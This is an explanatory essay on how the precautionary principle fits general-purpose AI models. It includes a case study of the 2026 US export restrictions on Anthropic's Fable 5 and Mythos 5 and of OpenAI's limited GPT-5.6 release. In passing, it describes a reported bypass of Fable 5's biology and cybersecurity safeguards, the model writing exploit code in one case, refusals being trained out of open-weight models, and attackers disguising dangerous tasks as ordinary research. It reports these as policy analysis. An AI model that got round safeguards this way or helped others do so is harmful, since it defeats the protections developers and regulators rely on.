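# Why general-purpose AI models strain precautionary regulation

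## Precaution, hazard and general-purpose AI models

The precautionary principle is the rule that serious possible harm can justify protective action before scientists have established the harm. Governments developed it to address pollutants, toxic substances and damage to the ozone layer. In the past few years people have argued for applying it to artificial intelligence, though not always by name. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month halt to the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No halt followed (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

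An AI model is an unusual thing for a regulator to restrict. It is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted by a training process rather than written by a programmer. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, most of which its developer did not choose in advance. The same model can draft a contract, find a flaw in a piece of software and explain how a virus enters a cell, using the same underlying abilities. Models at or near the highest capability reached so far are called frontier models. Withdrawing a pesticide takes one product away from farmers, but withdrawing a frontier model because of what it can explain about viruses also takes it away from lawyers and programmers. The dispute therefore keeps returning to whether a hazard in a model justifies restricting the whole model. People on all sides of it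 use the key terms loosely.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is usually summarized as "better safe than sorry." Asbestos, an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, shows the motive for it. Regulators could disregard the danger until someone proved the link to lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

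The standard weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, states may not treat "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A government can still decline to act because the remedy costs too much, or because the damage would be slight and easy to repair. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reports the critics' complaint that the weak form is true but trivial, since no reasonable person waits for complete certainty. He disagrees, because he reads it as counting against any decision procedure that stalls when numerical estimates are missing, as some traditional cost-benefit analysis does.

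Strong forms tell people to act. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American group, convened 32 scientists, lawyers and activists, and SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) carries the statement they agreed. When an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, precautionary measures "should be taken", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The words "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective" are gone, and the proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof. Stronger still, and older than either text, is the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982). It covers activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature, and as long as the possible damage is still partly unknown, such activities "should not proceed". Carried over literally to general-purpose models, that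 sentence would stop all of them, since nobody fully understands the potential effects of a system whose uses nobody has listed. (Critics add that strong forms forbid every option, including the precautions themselves.)

The different wordings of the principle share a structure: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what action then follows. The encyclopedia quotes a general form by the economist Alan Randall, in which evidence stronger than *E* of a threat more serious than *T* calls for a remedy more potent than *R*. Changing any of the three can change the principle a great deal. Steel offers two versions for irreversible harm. In one, the mere possibility of the harm is enough to ban the activity. In the other, some scientific evidence of the harm means that people should substitute an alternative if a feasible one exists. Both versions are precautionary, and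 much of the AI debate that sounds like a dispute for or against precaution is about where to set *E* and *R*.

Even with the settings fixed, someone still has to choose a rule for deciding under uncertainty, and the candidates conflict. The encyclopedia works through an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate would do some harm to land animals that drink from it (value −5), and the death of the lake would be worse (−12). Some scientists think the iron will save the lake, others that the lake will recover by itself, and others that it will die either way. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome is −17 with the iron (the lake dies anyway) and −12 without it. Minimax regret, the rule of minimising the largest possible shortfall from the best available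 outcome, favours adding the iron, because the largest shortfall is 5 with it and 7 without it. Each rule has defenders who call it the precautionary one.

Minimax regret gives weight to forgone benefits, which are a large part of the argument when a model has thousands of uses. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, therefore keeps maximin for cases where the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the threats are realistic, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum. Buying insurance meets these conditions. A frontier model arguably meets the condition about probabilities, but it fits the one about gains poorly unless the feared outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it, as people who fear human extinction from AI tend to believe.

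### Proportionality

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is an attempt to turn the principle into a procedure, as guidance that changes no law. Officials first identify potentially dangerous effects and commission as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. If the evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain, the decision whether to act is, in the Commission's words, "eminently political". Acting can mean a ban, a research programme or a public warning, and doing nothing can also be a legitimate response.

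Any measure then has to pass several tests, of which proportionality matters most here. It must achieve the level of protection that society has chosen, without going further than that level requires or aiming at zero risk. Regulators should consider less restrictive alternatives, such as reducing exposure, tightening controls or setting provisional limits, provided that these "achieve an equivalent level of protection". A milder measure can therefore replace a ban only if it protects as well as the ban would. For AI models, this depends on a disputed factual question: whether filters or restricted access protect as well as withholding the model. The Commission says that a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others. It also concedes that an incomplete risk assessment may leave regulators with few options, which pushes them towards blunt measures.

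Regulators must weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, though the Commission gives the protection of public health more weight than economic considerations. This priority usually favours restricting pesticides, but it is less clear whether it favours restricting a general-purpose model, because doing so can also harm health, for example by limiting help with diagnosis or drug research. Measures are also provisional. They last as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk too high for society to accept, and regulators must re-examine them as results come in.

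For medicines, pesticides and food additives, the Commission explains, the law treats a product as hazardous until the business has done the scientific work to show otherwise. For other products, consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger, and the Commission would shift that burden to the business only case by case. Where the burden falls affects what anyone finds out about the risks. A company that must show safety has a reason to investigate, while a company whose product is presumed safe may, as the encyclopedia points out, deliberately avoid investigating.

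The precautionary principle was not written with software in mind. Principle 15 concerns the environment, and the Commission extended precaution to human, animal and plant health. Druzin and colleagues go further. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI while the chance of human extinction remains uncertain. They acknowledge that the principle's exact legal scope is still debated, and their conclusion depends on that debate being settled in their favour.

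### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. The Commission describes risk assessment in four steps that keep the two separate. Assessors identify the hazard, characterise it (how severe the effects are, and at what dose), appraise exposure, and only then estimate the risk.

Suppose a pesticide has no harmful effect on laboratory animals at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day (an invented figure). Toxicologists commonly divide this dose by 100 to allow for differences between species and between individuals. That gives an acceptable daily intake of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, or 6 milligrams for a person weighing 60 kilograms. Regulators can then limit spraying and residues to keep people's dietary intake below that level. Farmers continue to use the pesticide,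 although it is as toxic as before.

According to the Commission, evaluators adopt no acceptable daily intake for substances they recognise as genotoxic or carcinogenic. Regulators therefore have no safe dose on which to base a residue limit for a pesticide that damages DNA. If they ban it, they do so because of the harm it can cause, however little of it people eat. For certain toxic contaminants, evaluators use a middle course of keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable.

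For an AI model, the hazard is an ability, such as the ability to give a novice working instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Exposure depends on how many people can reach the model, what safeguards it has, how many of those people want to do harm, and whether they have a laboratory. Tests of what a model can do measure hazard. If a model lacks the ability, it poses no risk of that kind. If it has the ability, the risk may be anywhere from negligible to grave, depending on exposure, which the tests don't measure. There is also no dose-response curve for access to a chatbot. Under the Commission's approach, the lack of a curve does not justify inaction, but it makes a restriction calibrated to exposure much harder to design than a residue limit.

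### General-purpose, dual-use and open-weight models

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. Its skills in contract law and chemistry both come out of this process rather than being programmed one at a time. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. The European Union's AI Act has its own legal definition of a general-purpose model, but here the term means a model whose developer cannot list its uses in advance and often cannot list its abilities either. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) call such models a "generalist technology" and worry especially about unforeseen misuses that no existing evaluation covers.

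Grinbaum and Adomaitis also clarify the term "dual-use", which has two established meanings. In export control law, it describes an item with both civil and military applications. In the life sciences, it describes research that promises large benefits but could also cause grave harm. If the term covered anything usable for good or ill, it would include kitchen knives, which are used in at least half of knife crimes, though nobody blames their manufacturers. They suggest reserving it for things with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. For AI models, the important feature is that the same ability serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Both defenders and attackers need to find flaws in a program, whether to patch them or to exploit them.

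Grinbaum and Adomaitis's main precedent is influenza research. Scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air among mammals, and justified the work as a protection for public health. After an outcry, the United States froze federal funding for this kind of experiment while other virology continued. It lifted the freeze only in 2017, once it had a framework for overseeing such work. Much of the policy argument about AI depends on a technical question, which is whether a restriction can target part of a trained model as precisely. Grinbaum and Adomaitis hold that the potential for misuse is always present in the model itself, even when the user is unaware of it, but this claim describes a hazard and does not establish the size of the risk.

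The level of exposure depends on the stage the model has reached. Training produces the weights. Testing, which may begin during training and continue long after it, examines what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Internal use comes next, when the developer's staff use the model for work such as coding or research, sometimes months before release. Release makes the model available to selected customers or the public. In application, other companies build it into products such as legal search tools or hospital note-taking software, which gives it a specific purpose for the first time. The hazard exists from training onwards, so a rule that applies only from release does not cover what happens inside the company before then.

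Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. They can then refuse a request, close an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights, though the training data and code may stay private. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter an open-weight model, including by training away its refusals. Researchers can study such a model freely, and users do not depend on the developer's goodwill, but nobody can recall the copies. The Commission's guidance that regulators should revise a precaution as evidence arrives works tolerably well for hosted models, because developers can loosen or tighten restrictions within hours. For open-weight models, the only revision possible is to publish weights that were previously held back.

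### Where a rule can act

Lawmakers can address the same hazard, such as a model's ability to help people weaponise pathogens, in four ways. A model-level rule applies to the model regardless of its use, and might forbid release until the developer has tested for that ability and added safeguards. A use-based rule applies to an application or an act, and would punish the attempt to make a weapon or set conditions for AI tools in laboratories. An entity-based rule applies to the developer because of its size or activity, and could require a company that spends heavily on frontier research to secure its weights, report incidents and undergo outside audits for all its models. Lawmakers can also build resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, by funding and legally requiring disease surveillance, vaccine production and hospital capacity in advance. This approach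 assumes that some dangerous help will reach people whatever the other rules require.

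## How a restriction aimed at one hazard reaches nearly every use

The argument that a model-level rule aimed at one hazard will restrict the whole model has five steps, and the last two follow from the first three.

1. The ability that makes a model hazardous is also the ability that makes it useful.
2. Nobody can separate the harmful help from the useful help at the point where the rule applies.
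3. The hazard triggers the rule, whatever a particular customer is doing with the model.
4. The rule therefore restricts every use.
5. The cost of the rule therefore grows with the breadth of the technology, while the harm it prevents does not.

There is good evidence that beneficial and dangerous work can draw on the same ability. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described a test on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this. The company believes the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives older examples. Makers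 of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. These are a developer's own accounts, and shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict. They establish the overlap but don't measure how much harm the ability could do.

### The same argument applied to a drug

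Warfarin, a common blood thinner, prevents strokes by slowing clotting, which is also how it causes dangerous bleeding. The overlap between benefit and hazard is therefore not unique to AI, and if anything it is closer in warfarin.

It is much easier to separate benefit from harm with warfarin than with a general-purpose model. A doctor can test a patient's blood, adjust the dose and keep the drug away from someone with a bleeding ulcer. The patient has good reason to tell the doctor the truth because the patient would suffer the harm, whereas someone who misuses a model harms strangers and has good reason to lie. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

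Medicines regulators also tie the trigger to a use. They approve a drug for a stated condition and weigh its hazards against its benefits for patients who have that condition, which is why they accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would refuse in a headache pill. A general-purpose model has no stated use. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that software built for a single purpose, such as scoring loan applications or screening tenants, raises a common set of concerns about fairness and transparency, so one rule can sensibly cover all of it. People use general-purpose models for everything from children's stories to legal drafting, and the concerns differ with each use. A legislator who wants a single rule for the whole model has to drop the details that make each use worrying, which leaves little except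 technical properties such as its size and the computing used to train it. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A threshold based on computing can miss the hazard, catching a climate model but letting through a misinformation bot that took little computing to train.

Withdrawing warfarin would hurt people at risk of clots, though many could switch to another blood thinner. Even a drug rarely has a single purpose, because doctors also prescribe outside the approved uses. But withdrawing a general-purpose model affects every kind of user at once, as Anthropic's customers found when it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, describes models like Mythos as both weapons and ordinary software. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he rejects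 licensing modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration because he thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency to handle. Even if an agency could handle them all, withdrawing a model over one hazard would still disrupt its other uses.

### What people use the models for

How much a restriction on a whole model disrupts depends on what people use the model for. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues ran automated classifiers over a representative sample of conversations from the consumer version of OpenAI's chatbot. The sample contained about 1.1 million conversations from between May 2024 and July 2025, according to a secondary summary by Grounding Page. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Tutoring alone was about 10% of messages, according to the United Nations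 University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Computer programming was only 4.2%, according to National Review, which cites the same research. More than 70% of use was unrelated to work. The sample covers only the consumer product, so it excludes companies' use of OpenAI's models in their own software.

For the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled Claude conversations continuously and used a classifier to sort each one into more than 30 categories by its main output. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of conversations, and the share would be larger if the count included Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline,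 as on an average day in May.

Use is also becoming less concentrated. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai accounted for 19% of traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. Those figures come from Anthropic's previous Economic Index, which drew on one million conversations sampled over a week, including some from customers who reach Claude through their own software.

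None of these headline categories isolates biology or security. A question about vaccines and a question about boilers both count as explanations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title, acknowledges that outside researchers have little else to compare their findings with. It sorted conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan largely by the platforms' own categories, because the only descriptions of use across all ChatGPT users rely on them.

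Fable 5's safeguards provide the closest thing to a count of how often users raise potentially hazardous subjects. At launch, Anthropic used classifiers to send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, along with suspected attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competitor's model. The classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. Because they blocked almost all biology queries at that stage, the figure is a fair but rough guide to how rarely these customers raised such subjects. It includes false alarms, and biologists who had heard about the block may have gone elsewhere.

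In August Anthropic revised the biology filter and cut these interruptions by about 85% in its own tests, largely by allowing everyday health and educational questions. In September some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interruptions on cybersecurity as well, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The share of sessions that come near a serious hazard is therefore probably well under 5%. But the number of sessions is a poor measure of value, since an hour of drug design may be worth more than many sessions about recipes.

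### A worked example

Suppose a model has a million users, 40 of whom are dangerous, and each user gains $500 a year from it. If nobody intervenes, the 40 cause four serious harms a year, such as a ransomware attack that closes a hospital. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative. The table's last column compares each restriction with the one above it.

| Restriction | Benefit lost per year | Harms avoided, out of 4 | Benefit lost per harm avoided | Extra loss per extra harm avoided |
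|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must report dangerous abilities and incidents | $0.5 million | 0.2 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Model refuses requests in hazardous domains | $25 million | 2 | $12.5 million | $13.6 million |
| Only vetted customers may use the model | $200 million | 3 | $67 million | $175 million |
| Ban | $500 million | 4 | $125 million | $300 million |

If each harm costs society $50 million, the reporting duty and the refusals are worth having, while vetting and the ban cost more than they save.

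Most of this is due to the model's breadth. If the same 40 people were among 2,000 users of a program that only designed viral shells, and each user still gained $500, a ban would lose $1 million a year, or $250,000 per harm avoided. Banning the general-purpose model loses 500 times as much per harm avoided because its other 998,000 users add benefits and no danger. If the number of dangerous users rose in proportion to the total, the loss per harm avoided would stay the same however popular the model became. The claim that this loss grows with breadth therefore assumes that new uses, such as tax returns and recipes, mostly attract harmless people. That assumption seems safe for recipes but weaker for programming.

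Rival models need not change the cost per harm avoided. Suppose everybody can switch to a competitor that is 80% as good for every purpose. The ban then loses $100 million and prevents 0.8 of a harm, which is still $125 million per harm avoided. The ratio gets worse only if dangerous users find substitutes more easily than ordinary users do, for instance because they are more willing to run an open-weight model that someone has trained not to refuse. It also gets worse if the harms were never likely. Wang and colleagues point out that someone who wants to build a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and where those barriers hold, restricting the model prevents less harm.

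The same comparison can be made for one possible catastrophe costing $10 trillion instead of the four harms, assuming the restrictions reduce its probability in the same proportions as before (5%, 50%, 75% and 100%). If the probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected loss is $100 million, and refusing hazardous requests is worth its cost but vetting is not. At 1 in 10,000 the expected loss is $1 billion, so vetting becomes worthwhile and a ban is better than doing nothing. But moving from vetting to a ban would cost another $300 million and remove only another $250 million of expected loss. At 1 in 5,000 the ban is worth the extra cost. The best choice therefore shifts from refusing hazardous requests to a ban as the probability rises twentyfold, but Wang and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to assign a precise probability to catastrophes of this kind because there is little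 or no historical data.

A safeguard that can tell users apart changes the result more than anything else. Suppose one blocks 36 of the 40 dangerous users and wrongly blocks one ordinary user in a thousand. About 1,000 innocent people lose the model, or 28 for each dangerous user blocked, but their total loss is only $0.5 million. With the original four harms, that is about $140,000 per harm avoided, against $125 million for the ban. Even with a catastrophe at 1 in 5,000, adding a ban to the safeguard would cost nearly $500 million to remove $200 million of expected loss. The ban would be worthwhile again if the safeguard caught fewer than about three quarters of dangerous users. If it caught only half, for example, the remaining expected loss would be $1 billion. A catch rate measured on ordinary misuse probably overstates how well a safeguard prevents catastrophes, because anyone capable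 of causing one is also likely to be good at evading safeguards.

### Risks on every side

The worked example counts lost benefits as a harm, but strong forms of the precautionary principle leave them out. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes this omission in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argues that the strong principle is useless as a guide because every option, including doing nothing, carries a possible serious harm that nobody can rule out, so the principle forbids them all. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but the delay denies good drugs to patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal.

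The objection applies to AI with little change. Releasing a model that is very good at finding software flaws may help attackers, but withholding it may leave the flaws unpatched. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people consider some of the consequences and overlook others. They feel losses more strongly than forgone gains, and they focus on hazards that come easily to mind. People can easily imagine a pandemic that began with a chatbot, but the patients whose treatment arrived a year late are hard even to identify.

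He calls the weak principle sensible and would let the response grow with the evidence, from more research to public disclosure to controls. The numbers are open to wide dispute even for a well-studied poison. In his example, cutting the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives, at a cost of about $1.8 million to $40 million or more per life.

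One reply is to keep the strong principle but confine it to catastrophic harm. Druzin and colleagues do this for AI by basing their case on human extinction. People can recover from a year without a useful model but not from extinction, so the principle no longer condemns both options equally. Sunstein partly supports this. He observes that most people would accept a sure loss of $20 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the expected loss from the gamble is only $19.80, and he allows that a democratic government may share their caution about disasters. In the worked example, that caution could justify a ban at a probability of 1 in 10,000.

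Without a minimum probability, however, the reply brings back the paralysis. Druzin and colleagues rely on general agreement that the risk of extinction is "non-zero", which is also true of many things that nobody proposes to ban. Their stronger evidence is a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers questioned believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This is evidence that informed people find the danger plausible, and Sunstein's reading of the strong principle requires a threshold of scientific plausibility. It doesn't settle what to do when both choices risk catastrophe, as they would if a natural pandemic arrived while a ban was delaying the model best able to speed up a vaccine.

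Wang and colleagues generally prefer rules on uses, but they reach a similar exception by different reasoning. They accept rules on the technology itself if rules on conduct are demonstrably impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. Their model case is nuclear safety, because contamination is too severe and irreversible for regulators to wait until after the damage. In biosecurity, they distinguish the worry that AI will help novices make biological weapons from the worry that it will help people discover deadlier pathogens. Restricting a model to vetted biologists would help a good deal against novices, but much less against a trained biologist looking for a deadlier pathogen.

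## The 2026 restrictions on Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted organisations, although no law required it to. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, and Anthropic judged at the time that no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. The organisations received access for defensive security work through a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes them as a handful, while AInauten's *Mythos-Fall zeigt, warum KI-Exportkontrollen an Software scheitern* puts the number at about 150.

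Less than three months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that send requests in hazardous domains to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. The hazard was the same in both versions, and Anthropic tried to control exposure by filtering requests to Fable and restricting who could use Mythos. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme that let developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release.

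### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days, and the company told senior officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*. The next day, officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, an administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Export controls were "a last resort", according to the government's account in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

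Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world used either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, because export law can treat giving them access to controlled technology as an export. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

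Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations on a government list |
| From 1 July | The public | US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

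### What hazard the government alleged

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain why he thought so. The official who spoke to Axios instead emphasized another company's claim to have bypassed the safeguards, which had alarmed the administration, and said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) finds that report curious because officials would plausibly have told Anthropic, which did not mention it.

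These explanations call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a bypass with a better filter and deal with a hostile customer by closing their account. But if the government needed time to strengthen its own systems, no change to Fable 5 would have been enough. David Sacks, a White House adviser, treated the matter as a bypass. InfoQ (2026) reports that he hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem and the model would then return to general release.

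In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee. When a member asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and attributed the department's assessment work to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

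Anthropic began disputing the government's evidence on the first evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the flaws Anthropic saw were minor and already known. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledges that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model that Anthropic tested on the same task produced the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a rival, Kimi K2.7.

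Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outsiders reached a similar one. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* cites dozens of security practitioners who said the reported bypasses showed no unique hacking ability. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted.

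He may still have been right to act on 12 June. Officials had a day-old report from a credible company, and by Anthropic's count hundreds of millions of people could reach the model. A short suspension while someone checked the report is close to what the European Commission means by a provisional measure. Dilyn Loveless, an export attorney, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability that export controls exist to govern. The government's case is weaker on proportionality, because a worldwide licence requirement with 90 minutes' notice left little room to look for a milder measure.

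### What customers lost

Fable 5's safeguards already blocked most requests in hazardous domains, so almost all the uses the public lost on 12 June were ones nobody had called hazardous. Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued to overturn the order, had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada.

The loss was smaller than the number of users suggests. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available, so for about two and a half weeks most customers lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model. They also learned that they could lose access again. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," one person told Axios (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington research organisation, expected customers to see the same risk in future models from OpenAI and Google. A company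 that keeps a second supplier ready because of that risk goes on paying for it after the restriction ends.

Mythos 5's users lost something harder to replace. Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and its customers were defenders. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports on an open letter in which security leaders called the order unilateral disarmament and argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. These two points are in tension if they concern the same ability, since defenders lose little when nearly equal tools are available elsewhere. They are easier to reconcile when the two models are considered separately. The reported bypass of Fable 5 gave attackers abilities they could find in other models, while the shutdown of Mythos 5 took from defenders a tool they could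 not yet match.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said the listed organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

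Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by them. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests and answers) which, by its own measurement, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also wrongly flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so some programmers were still affected after access was restored.

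The other change was that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also offered officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Most of these commitments concern later releases and did not make Fable 5 safer in June. The government seems to have wanted more control over releases in general, as well as a fix for Fable 5.

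Axios could not establish how Anthropic had met the government's concerns by 26 June. The new classifier that Anthropic gave as its explanation applies to Fable 5, not to the model that returned that day. Officials did not make clear why a fear about China and Russia required a licence for every country, how organisations got onto the list, or whether the government had strengthened its own systems by the time it relented. The reported access by a China-linked group remains unconfirmed.

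### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that it would first release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a "small group of trusted partners". OpenAI had previewed the model's capabilities to the government. The government had asked for the limited release and knew who the partners were. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the company calling the limited release a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the following weeks.

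OpenAI complied without an export order like Anthropic's, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight. Kessler made the connection in July, when he told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote, according to CNA.

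His complaint reflects a real difference between the restriction and a safeguard inside the model. A trusted partner could use GPT-5.6 for security work or for marketing copy, while everyone else had to wait, however harmless their plans. The restriction also came before the public had any access, so it disrupted no existing work. In that respect, delay harms users less than withdrawal, though the benefits they miss are harder to see. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) treats the episode as further evidence that American officials are overseeing frontier models through existing powers and informal coordination, without a law written for AI.

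### A line drawn by nationality

For 18 days in June, a restriction prompted by one hazard blocked every use of Fable 5, a general-purpose model. The model became unavailable because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans, whereas the argument in the previous section depends on nobody being able to separate harmful help from useful help. Even a perfect nationality check would have cut off a Canadian lawyer and left an American criminal with access. If Lutnick had given a few weeks' notice, or Anthropic had already verified its customers' nationality, most Americans could have kept using the model.

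Commerce relied on an existing export-control statute. Mayer Brown considers it novel to treat remote use of a model as an export, and unprecedented to require a worldwide licence on grounds that the regulations tie to particular countries. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also called this use of the statute unprecedented, as summarised in Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026). They correctly expected that Commerce would probably retract the order after negotiations. A purpose-built law could name the dangerous ability, set a standard of evidence and let the developer respond, so the June order is weak evidence that model-level rules must be this blunt. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process.

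Some of the difficulty would remain under a better law. The American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and Amazon still found a bypass within days. Even if regulators had to approve models before release, someone would need an emergency power afterwards, and would sometimes have to decide within hours on thin evidence whether to use it. A bypass alone could not be sufficient grounds. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, and argued that applying such a standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

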